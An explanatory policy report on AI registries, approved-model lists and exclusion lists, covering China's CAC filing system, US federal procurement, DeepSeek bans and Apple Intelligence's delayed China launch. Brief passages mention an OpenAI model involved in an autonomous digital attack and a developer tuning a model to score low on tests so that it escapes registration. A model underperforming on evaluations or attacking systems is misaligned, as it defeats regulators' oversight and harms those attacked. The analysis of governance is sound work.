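# Do Registries and Approved-Model Lists Constrain Which AI Systems Get Used?

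## What the lists are and how to tell whether they work

Governments, app stores and employers use lists of AI systems to decide which ones a company may offer, an agency may buy or a worker may use. In China, a firm must get its chatbot onto a national list before offering it to the public. A US federal agency looking for a chatbot searches a marketplace of cloud services that have passed a government security review. An employer may block every chatbot but one on its network.

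Other industries have long worked this way. European chemical suppliers register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration keeps registries of drugs, medical devices and food facilities. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites such precedents in arguing for national registries of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It argues that without registries, governments depend on what developers choose to tell them. Whether a list also changes which systems people use is a separate and harder question, partly because the word "list" covers arrangements with very different powers.

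### Registries, allowlists and exclusion lists

A registry is an official record of AI systems or of the companies that provide them. In a pure registry, a developer submits information, an official stores it, and the system goes on sale whatever the entry contains. The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems comes fairly close. In a 2024 survey of AI rules, the research group Convergence Analysis expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory, with other parts of the EU's AI Act imposing the heavier duties.

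An allowlist names the systems that people may use and bars all others. An exclusion list names systems or suppliers that people may not use and permits everything else. A new model is therefore off limits under an allowlist until someone approves it, but permitted under an exclusion list until someone adds it to the list. When developers release new models every few weeks, this difference strongly affects which models people may use.

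Drafters of exclusion lists try to avoid the problem by naming suppliers instead of products. A US defence law, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek's AI, and any "successor artificial intelligence", from Pentagon systems. The ban also covers High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20 percent. A new DeepSeek model is therefore banned as soon as it appears, but an equally capable model from an unrelated Chinese company is banned only if the Secretary of Defense acts against that company separately. The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research and testing.

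A single rule can turn a registry into an allowlist. McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that requires only reporting, with no licences or mandatory standards. But they also propose that businesses using frontier models check that those models are registered, and pay fines if they use one that is not. That rule would effectively ban a bank or a phone maker from using an unregistered model. McKernon and colleagues compare this duty to American employers' duty to verify that a new hire may work in the country. They expect it to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public money.

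The proposal depends on control points, meaning places where someone can check the list and refuse a system. Without one, a list is only a record, whatever its title. Cloud hosts, app stores, purchasing offices and company networks can all be control points.

### Four regimes

China's national internet regulator keeps a list of services and applications, not of models alone. A public generative AI service that runs its own model must go through filing (*bei'an*), which includes a security assessment. An application that calls an already filed model needs only registration, a lighter procedure with the regulator's local office. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, every live application must also display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, which app stores and users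 can check.

The legal basis is a set of 2023 rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must file. The rules do not cover companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider that breaks the rules can expect a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault, and a suspension if it refuses or the case is serious. The regulator can call on other agencies to take "technical measures", presumably blocking, against a non-compliant service from abroad. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the filing system to a registry that regulators set up under a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, because they were worried about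 how apps were distributing news, and then reused for each later set of rules.

The US government uses more than one list for federal purchasing. FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services, certifies products, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, negotiates contracts that agencies can use to order them. The GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its approved vendors in August 2025, according to Reuters' *US agency approves OpenAI, Google, Anthropic for federal AI vendor list* (2025). It now says its AI agreements reach roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Each agency must still authorize a certified product before its staff use it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a clause that reserves the government's right to suspend use of a model "at any time".

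FedRAMP certifies a service, and the model inside it can change while its listing stays. Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal users in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier.

The US government also keeps exclusion lists for its own offices, and the Pentagon's list now has a civilian counterpart. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The department issued the order in late July 2026 but didn't make it public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies,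 prompting angry response from China*.

In app-store review, a private company decides which apps its store carries. It checks each app on submission and can refuse it or remove it later. It approves an app from a particular developer, but the model behind the app may run on a server the reviewer never examines. Apple and Google review apps under their own rules. In China, app stores also help enforce the state's list. Huawei has added a specific check for generative AI filing to its store review, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on the regulator's campaign against AI abuses. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo have set strict entry rules for developers and retest apps already in their stores, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). A product whose maker refuses to fix a violation risks fines, delisting or closure.

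An IT or security department usually writes a company's allowlist. The list names tools and often the people who may use them, since an employer may want its lawyers on one system and its programmers on another. Software does most of the checking. When FedRAMP (2025) set out which AI services it would certify first, it asked for the features that make this control possible: single sign-on, so that staff enter through a company account; automatic creation and removal of those accounts; permissions based on a person's role; and live usage statistics. These features control the use of approved tools. To keep staff off other tools, an employer can use network filters, restrictions on what staff can install, and discipline. None of these works very well on a worker's own phone, and unapproved use of AI tools is common enough to have a name, "shadow AI".

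### Hosted and open-weight models

How much these gatekeepers can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs only on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never have a copy of the model. The developer can close an account, block a whole country or withdraw the model from everyone, and a government with power over the developer or its cloud host can order any of these steps.

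An open-weight model has no single place where access can be shut off, because its developer has published the parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model from a copy of them, or modify it and pass it on under another name. If the developer takes down the download page, existing copies still work.

Enforcement then falls to organizations such as the employer that manages the user's laptop, the agency that signs the software contract, or the store that carries a finished app. Each can exclude the model from what it controls but has little influence beyond that. China's rules have a similar limit, because a company that downloads a model for internal work isn't offering a service to the public, so it has nothing to file.

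DeepSeek falls under both cases because it runs a hosted chatbot and also publishes weights. An agency can stop the chatbot by blocking its address, but that doesn't stop an American software firm from running the published weights on American servers, inside a product with a different name. The federal order covers such products by requiring agencies to remove third-party applications built on DeepSeek's technology. However, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking third-party products as a major challenge. The order also does not cover private computers or personal use.

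Contract drafters have begun to write the distinction into their terms. The GSA clause separates open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the architecture, code and data. A main contractor must pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down for a model with only published weights, but need not do so for a fully open one. The duty therefore falls on a contractor that the agency can identify and hold to account, which is about as close to a control point as an open-weight model allows.

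### What counts as constraint

A list constrains use if people use different systems from the ones they would have used without it. The comparison is with a world that nobody observes, and most of the difficulty in judging these lists comes from that. For any barred system, the effect is

effect = use without the list − use with the list

and only the second quantity is open to measurement, often only in part.

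An imaginary employer blocks a chatbot that 400 of its staff use. A month later, 200 of them have moved to the approved tool, 50 have given up on chatbots, and 150 still use the blocked one on their phones. The security department sees no traffic to the chatbot on the network and reports a complete success. But 60 of the 400 would have switched to a newer product within the month anyway, leaving 340 users without the block. The block therefore reduced the number of users by 190, less than half of the 400 that the security department would infer from the network log.

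Whether 190 is a good result depends on what the list was for. The 200 who moved to the approved tool show substitution, a switch from a blocked system to another that does the same job. If the employer feared that company data would end up with one particular supplier, substitution is what it wanted. If it feared something that any good chatbot can do, the block has achieved very little.

Compliance is also a poor measure of constraint, because a full register of well-behaved companies may record only what they would have done anyway. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary, which made an early proposal for registering large models, conceded that most or all of those who complied would be people who meant no harm. It saw a benefit in this, because failure to register would point the police towards those who deserved a closer look.

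The figures that list-keepers publish don't show how much a list constrains use. China's list held 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, a rise of two-thirds in ten months. Registered applications more than doubled over the same period, from 435 to 955. In a booming market, the list would grow like this whether the regulator was strict or turned nobody away. The total doesn't show how many applicants failed, how many companies never applied, or how many changed their products to pass, which may be the list's largest effect. It also doesn't show how users are spread across the services. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) reports more than 700 million users alongside the 1,245 services, but a handful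 of services could account for nearly all of those users.

Removal counts are no better as a measure of whether a list works. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, the Chinese regulator reported action against more than 14,000 AI products. That total combines websites, apps and software agents, and it counts missing filings together with unlabelled content and weak safety filters. It doesn't show how many people used those products or what they turned to next. The count would also be zero if a list deterred every offender.

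A ban can also cover a product that nobody was using. ChinaTechNews pointed out that when the order against DeepSeek became public, no disclosure suggested that federal agencies had the company's models in operational systems. The order may still matter by stopping purchases that agencies would have made next year, but it probably had little immediate effect. Evidence of use is also lacking for approved products. FedRAMP believes that agencies already make wide use of the AI services it certified in its pilot phase, but *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) quotes a statement in which it admits that it lacks the data to show this.

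Better evidence exists, though it is uneven. The most informative cases are natural experiments, in which a government or supplier abruptly cuts off access and researchers compare what people did before and after, ideally against a similar group that kept its access. Audits are narrower: a tester tries to obtain a system that should be unavailable and records how often the attempt succeeds. In workplaces, network logs show what people do on company equipment but not on their personal phones. Surveys can cover personal phones too, if workers admit to using AI on them. Download counts for open-weight models roughly indicate how much circulates outside any list, but they are a poor measure of use because a downloaded model may never be run and one copy can serve thousands of people.

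Theory can identify the conditions under which a list should affect which AI systems get used, but not the size of the effect. Official records, purchasing contracts and statutes, including the recent laws that create registers of frontier models, establish what a list covers and what its keeper may do about a breach. Case reports show whether a government used such a power when it had a reason to, but the cases that reach the press are rarely typical.

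## Theory: when a list should change what people use

Most lists of AI systems work through someone who can refuse to host or buy a system. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented. His cases included accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire illegal immigrants. A cloud host or purchasing office that checks a list of AI systems has a similar role. The check's effect depends on four conditions.

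### Four conditions

For a list to change what people use, any use of the barred system has to pass through a control point, as it does on a filtered office network but not on a worker's own phone. Hosted models have an additional control point at the developer's servers.

The checker also has to recognise the system, which is difficult when a product's maker can hide or swap the model inside it. A model's abilities can also change after a regulator has judged it to be below a threshold. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that further training, better prompts or added software tools can lift the model above that threshold.

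A list changes what people use only if a refusal is hard to get round. Getting round it may take money or time, mean accepting worse quality, or risk punishment, and the difficulty varies a lot between users. A worker who can switch to a phone loses a few seconds, while a bank would have to hide a supplier from its auditors to use a model that is probably only slightly better than the one it may use openly.

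Finally, users must have no equally good substitute that is also unlisted. Someone who can't get the barred model will often switch to the next best one, and if that is unlisted too, the list has changed little besides which supplier they use.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an allowlist leaves out a model that people would otherwise use for 100 units of work a month. At a control point, a checker recognises the model and blocks 70 of those units. The other 30 go ahead because they meet no check, or one that fails to recognise the model. Users still do 28 of the blocked units with the same model by another route, such as a personal account. The remaining 42 move to other models, with 21 going to a different unlisted model and 21 to a listed one.

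Use of the named model therefore falls by 42 units, but use of unlisted systems as a whole falls by only 21. Meanwhile, the checkers' log shows 70 units stopped. In general, starting from N units of use,

fall in use of the named model = N × c × (1 − r)

fall in use of all unlisted systems = N × c × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

where c is the share of use that checkers recognise and stop (0.7), r is the share of stopped use that returns by another route (0.4), and s is the share of the rest that moves to another unlisted system (0.5). The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

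| | Units stopped | Fall in use of the named model | Fall in use of all unlisted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 42 | 21 |
| Checkers stop all use (c = 1) | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Nobody gets round a refusal (r = 0) | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| Nobody moves to another unlisted system (s = 0) | 70 | 42 | 42 |
| Everyone moves to another unlisted system (s = 1) | 70 | 42 | 0 |

Substitution matters most in this example. Removing the unlisted substitutes would add 21 units to the fall in unlisted use, compared with 14 for closing every workaround and 9 for perfect checking. The three factors multiply, so fixing the weakest one helps most. If checkers could see only a tenth of all use, better checking would matter more. Substitution is also the easiest factor to overlook, because the log and the figures for the named model are the same whether everyone moves to another unlisted system or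 nobody does.

The formula also treats all use alike. People who badly want a barred model are more likely to get around the block, so the 58 units that remain may include most of the use that worried the list-keeper. The 21 units that move to a listed model reduce risk only if that model is safer.

### What removals miss

The example starts with a product already on the market, but developers may change a product or withhold it before they apply to have it listed. This anticipatory compliance leaves no refusal or removal to count. If the developer in the example had withheld its model from everyone, use of the model would have been lower by all 100 units instead of 42. With half of the would-be users choosing another unlisted system, total unlisted use would have been lower by 50 units, more than twice the effect of blocking.

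*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when rules can make non-compliant providers choose to stay out of a market. In the model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps its price according to how its product performs in tests. The regulator sees only the test results. The rules work if a non-compliant provider can't expect to earn back its fee under any licence, while every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

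Suppose entry costs 10, and a licensed provider can charge 30 if its product passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a 20 percent chance of passing expects revenue of 6 and stays out, while one with a 90 percent chance expects 27 and enters. The regulator has kept the first provider off the market without refusing it a licence.

Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if any random mixture of failing products also counts as failing. Checklists of separate requirements often break this condition. For example, if a rule requires more than 60 percent accuracy for both men and women, a model that scores 90 percent for men and 50 for women fails, and so does one with the reverse scores. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will average 70 percent for each group and pass, without improving either model. The regulator can tighten the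 rule to stop this, but it will then shut out some providers that meet the original requirement. The proof assumes that providers calculate their expected profits and act on them, and it covers who enters the market, not what users do afterwards.

Companies do redesign products to suit a rule. Guha and colleagues cite Nvidia, which responded to US export controls on powerful chips by designing slower ones that fell below the limit. Whether the controls succeeded depends on what the slower chips could still do. A redesign could be harder to spot in an AI model, since a developer could adjust the model to score too low on tests to trigger registration while keeping its real abilities.

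Registration may also improve behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite research in which hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect, and they suggest that AI developers might likewise set up better internal checks. This would change the systems people use even if everyone kept using the same brands.

Small companies are more likely to hold products back. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of government approval before release much more easily than start-ups can. An approval list could therefore shift use towards the largest developers even if the government approved every application it received.

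### The case for national registries

The main purpose of the best-known proposals for registries of large models is to inform governments. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) suggested a registration threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers of models above it would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the model or the data. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers would face penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry.

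That penalty matters because Hadfield and colleagues would also ban individuals, companies and government bodies from deploying or using an unregistered model. A developer could get onto the resulting allowlist just by answering the questions honestly.

McKernon and colleagues worked out the details a year later, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register a model before public release if it met any one of these example thresholds:

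- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data;
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10²³ operations in training, for a model trained mainly on data about a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make work in that field easier.

The developer would report its name and contact details, how open the model is, its size, the computing power behind it, and the amount and types of training data. It would also describe the model's general architecture and main uses, and how it protects the model from theft and monitors it after release. It would submit the results of any safety tests it had run, though the registry would not require particular tests. McKernon and colleagues would not ask where the training data came from or where the data centres are. They expected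 developers to resist both questions, and feared that leaked data centre locations could help an attacker.

Most of this information would help a regulator understand a model but would not lead a buyer to refuse it. McKernon and colleagues also propose a public, searchable database with a unique identifier for each registered model, and digital certificates that developers could show to customers. These would help buyers recognise a system.

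They would not solve it completely, because developers could register related models as one family. A new version would normally need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by a set margin, for example 20 percent in size. Otherwise, the developer would just report its name. This would spare developers a lot of paperwork, since the GPT-3 family alone had grown to at least fifty models. But a buyer could find a valid registration for a version that no official had looked at closely.

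The thresholds also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about a sixth to an eighth as many, and would no longer have to register the new model on the basis of computing power. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, as McKernon and colleagues expect, but a low threshold covers many more models. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and warned that even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a registry.

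Another option is to stop listing models. Ball and a co-author (2025) argue for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. This would avoid arguments about whether a new version counts as a new model, but buyers would not learn from a company-level rule which of the company's models to avoid.

### Would registration expose evaders?

Hadfield and colleagues expect failure to register to identify developers who deserve closer scrutiny. But an official can notice a missing entry only after learning from another source that the model exists.

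A missing entry also reveals little if honest developers often fail to register. Guha and colleagues describe the US database of clinical trials, where a study of a sample found that almost 55 percent of trials were breaking federal reporting rules. Sponsors could have been fined thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing them. A violation that common is hardly a sign of bad intentions. Using a registry to separate harmless developers from dangerous ones therefore depends on nearly all the harmless ones registering, which probably requires a simple form and real enforcement.

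One reply is that developers who evade registration still need customers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates the proposal so that commercial buyers must check whether a model is registered. Thousands of purchasing departments would then be checking for unregistered models, and foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. This reply works well for companies that want to sell to banks or hospitals, but poorly for developers that give their models away, sell to criminals or keep their models for themselves.

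Developers who evade a registry also need chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity and ultimate owners of customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) would also have cloud companies keep records for regulators, check customers' activity and act against those who break the rules. Officials could compare these records with the registry to find developers missing from it.

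A developer with its own data centre would escape checks on cloud customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that audits of data centres and reports on how companies use them could assure a government that nobody is secretly training a frontier model on its territory. But all these methods are meant to detect very large training runs. Someone who modifies an existing open-weight model may need only a small fraction of that computing power and would probably go unnoticed.

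Governments could also reward registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Werbach for registering AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, and a fuller version would give legal protections to the company that deploys the agent. Such protections could persuade careless or reluctant companies to register, but would matter less to someone planning a crime.

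### Does a record give anyone power?

A second objection is that a government can know all about a model without being able to stop anyone using it. McKernon and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless those who ignore it face consequences. The clinical trials database shows that penalties in the law aren't enough if officials won't impose them.

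Registration records can still help a regulator use its other powers. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator who receives several accident reports needs to know whether they concern the same model and whom to contact about it. They think registration is most clearly useful when it informs a decision the government has to make. On this view, a registry may be worth having even if it never changes what people use, but such a registry shouldn't count as a restriction on use.

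Hadfield goes further, arguing that registration could work as an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of affected models, and buyers required to check registration would stop using them. She suggests that software might need to check a model's status each time a customer sends a request. A suspension could then take effect quickly for hosted models. It would also avoid the problem of weak fines, because a supplier would lose sales as soon as its customers' software blocked the model.

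The off-switch is less convincing for open-weight models. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads such a model for internal use. She sees little urgency, reasoning that open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fall short of the frontier. That reasoning is out of date, since the best open-weight models are now only months behind the most capable hosted ones. A business running its own copy could also remove the registration check from the software, and officials might never find out.

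National borders also limit what suspending a model can achieve. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin separates rules on how people use AI from rules on developing more capable systems, and argues that no single country can restrict which capabilities exist. A country that suspends a model's registration can stop its own banks from buying the model, but a foreign developer can keep improving it and selling it elsewhere.

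## Official records: China's filing system

China already runs a list roughly like the one Hadfield proposes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its internet regulator, can keep a public chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing. The system has worked this way since 2023, and the CAC publishes each batch of accepted services. Its records contain some detail about the companies whose filings were accepted but almost none about the others.

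### How a service gets onto the list

Algorithm filing is the oldest part of the system. Rules that took effect in March 2022 required operators of recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and video apps, to report a service within ten working days of starting it. They had to give their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Because the service was already running by then, this was an ordinary registry. Late in 2022, rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for computer-generated or altered media, extended the duty to companies that offer such tools and companies that supply the underlying technology. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a provider for its consumer app and website, and as a technology supplier for the products it sells to businesses.

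A "public opinion" test decides which generative AI services must file. A 2018 regulation on security assessments uses the same test for forums, chat groups, live streams and other channels through which people can air opinions or organise. Officials read it broadly for generative AI. Bit Wise's study *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, found that the test covers all the usual public chatbots and image generators. Some people in the industry said officials had even applied it to products meant only for businesses.

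The 2023 rules on generative AI repeated the old filing duty with few changes, but the CAC began to apply it differently. It kept algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and added a second, much harder procedure for public generative AI services. This second procedure is the one that leads to the national list of filed services. As the lawyers described it to Bit Wise, it runs roughly like this:

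1. The company completes algorithm filing.
2. It tests the model and assembles its documents. These include a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts, so that officials can question the model before the public can.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, several times if necessary.
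5. The CAC accepts the filing, and the service joins the published list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents to the central CAC, so practice may differ between provinces. Some believed that the CAC had hired outside firms to do the testing. They also disagreed about whether a company starts the second procedure itself or waits for officials to ask. The procedure was changing every few months at the time, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline it and reduce the cost to companies.

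Applications that need only registration skip most of these steps. This spares small companies a second round of model testing, but it depends on the assumption that a model that behaved well in its developer's chatbot will also behave well in someone else's product.

In February 2026, Beijing's city government said that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average presumably includes only companies that completed the filing. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other place in China, so its officials have had the most practice, and companies elsewhere may well wait longer.

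### What the tests measure

The company tests its model against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It builds on a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
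- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as damage to their health, reputation or privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter most in services such as medical advice.

The required tests cover both the training data and the finished model.

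| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
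| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The chatbot has to answer nearly all of the test's questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The developer must teach the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

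These thresholds are a poor guide to how strict the process is, because the company writes the questions and grades the answers. The officials' own tests, which the CAC has not published, probably matter more. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

The listed risks are also mostly about content. None of the 31 is a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software or helping to design a pathogen. The 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass rate for any of these. Content risks and dangerous abilities overlap somewhat, since a model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse to help a terrorist. Still, a model that is exceptionally good at breaking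 into computer networks could pass every numbered test if it gave acceptable answers on subjects such as history and religion.

Human rights groups object to the same tests for a different reason. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and run, in addition to the older censorship of websites and media. If so, the filing system greatly affects Chinese users even when every applicant passes, because companies build different chatbots than they otherwise would have.

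The CAC could use the same procedure for other risks. It already gets access to models before launch and can hold them back, which is the hard part of regulating dangerous capabilities, and adding test questions would probably not require a new law. In July 2026, Chinese standard-setters added a standard in an adjacent area, the security of AI agents, to their drafting plan, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre on industrial security. Compliance will be mandatory, whereas the generative AI standard the CAC uses in filing is formally only a recommendation. The drafting plan doesn't show what the tests will be, and the agent standard could easily concentrate on data leaks and unauthorised purchases.

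### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers' observations that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan argued that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

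If Zhang is right, companies decide what to launch and the list is the government's record of it, but if Sheehan is right, the government decides what companies can launch.

The wording of the rules favours Zhang. The rules use the word "filing", and the 2022 rules they refer to allow a service to start before the company files anything. But the account that lawyers gave Bit Wise supports Sheehan on public chatbots, because a company that must hand over test accounts and then keep changing its model until officials are satisfied is applying for permission. When the CAC announced in July 2026 that seven AI services for phones had completed filing, Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) also called this regulatory approval.

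Zhang's description fits other parts of the system better. Algorithm filing is close to a formality, and an application built on a filed model needs only local registration. These lighter procedures account for most entries, so a lawyer whose clients build small applications could truthfully say that those clients never needed a licence.

Data on refusals would show how strict the licensing is, but the CAC publishes only acceptances. One of the lawyers doubted that a company can fail. A company whose model doesn't pass changes it and tries again, and some can spend a long time doing this. Even without an official refusal, the result is much the same for a start-up that runs out of money while it waits.

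In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 large models and that around 45 percent had filed successfully, which leaves about 168 without a successful filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and many of those were probably never meant to be offered to the public. Even if all 60 were unfiled, about 108 models from other developers were too. Some of these developers were presumably waiting, some sold only to businesses, and some may have given up. Only the CAC could distinguish between these groups.

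### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple's delay is the best documented. It announced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024. It launched them in the United States that October and in the European Union in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. Apple needed a domestic partner in China, and in February 2025 it agreed to use Alibaba's language model, Qwen. The features still hadn't launched there a year later.

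In March 2026 some users in China found they could download and switch on Apple Intelligence anyway. Apple blamed a software bug that had briefly given them models normally available only in other regions (Ma, 2026, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*). Apple fixed the bug quickly and said it was still going through the Chinese regulatory process.

The slip showed that the phones could run the features and that only a regional restriction maintained by Apple kept them turned off. The CAC didn't have to block any traffic or inspect any phones. Apple sells many iPhones in China and had far more to lose from a dispute with the government than from a late launch. A supplier with less at stake might not have fixed the bug.

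The CAC announced on 15 July 2026 that Apple Intelligence and six other services had completed filing. The other six came from Samsung and five Chinese brands: Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Nubia. According to Caixin, it was the first time the regulator had cleared models made specifically for smartphones. The announcement came 17 months after Apple's agreement with Alibaba, though outsiders can't tell how much of that time went on testing, rebuilding the product or politics.

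Besides filing, Apple needed network access permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones. It had the permits by mid-October, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Developers in China could try selected features from 3 November, as MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reported. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that Apple had confirmed a public launch for later that month, more than two years after the US launch.

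At launch, Apple's Chinese users will get basic features such as photo editing, but not the new AI version of Siri, the image generator Image Playground or the latest version of the custom emoji tool. The tools for generating text will also be limited. Apple may have left some of these features out for commercial or technical reasons, but most of them produce open-ended text or pictures, which are the outputs that the filing tests cover.

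Apple also seems to have changed how the system works. TechNode reported that code in a test version of iOS 27 referred to a "security mechanism" that a local company would supply and that phones would download and update automatically. Requests would stay on the phone. The code didn't identify the company or show what the mechanism does. The mechanism is probably a content filter, in which case automatic updates would let the supplier change what it catches after the CAC had accepted the filing.

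Reports differ on which model Chinese users will get. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* relays a Reuters report that Apple had trained its own model with Alibaba's support. The October permits reportedly covered Alibaba's Qwen and its image model, Tongyi Wanxiang. Both could be true if different features use different models. A buyer who knows that Apple Intelligence is on the CAC's list still doesn't know which model handles a given request.

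The list strongly reduced use of Apple's AI features in China. If Apple could have launched them there at the same time as in the EU, the rules delayed them by about 20 months in one of its largest markets, and almost nobody there used them during that time. The effect on people's use of AI in general was probably small, because an iPhone owner in Shanghai could install DeepSeek's or Alibaba's chatbot in a minute. But those chatbots were on the list, so this substitution served the CAC's purposes.

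### What the growing totals can prove

The CAC's notices give these totals for filed services:

| Date | Filed services | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 40 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 |

The number of services the CAC accepted rose sharply during the first half of 2026, which the average for the period doesn't show. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* that the CAC accepted 48 services in January and February. It lists another 72 for March and April, which leaves 120 for May and June.

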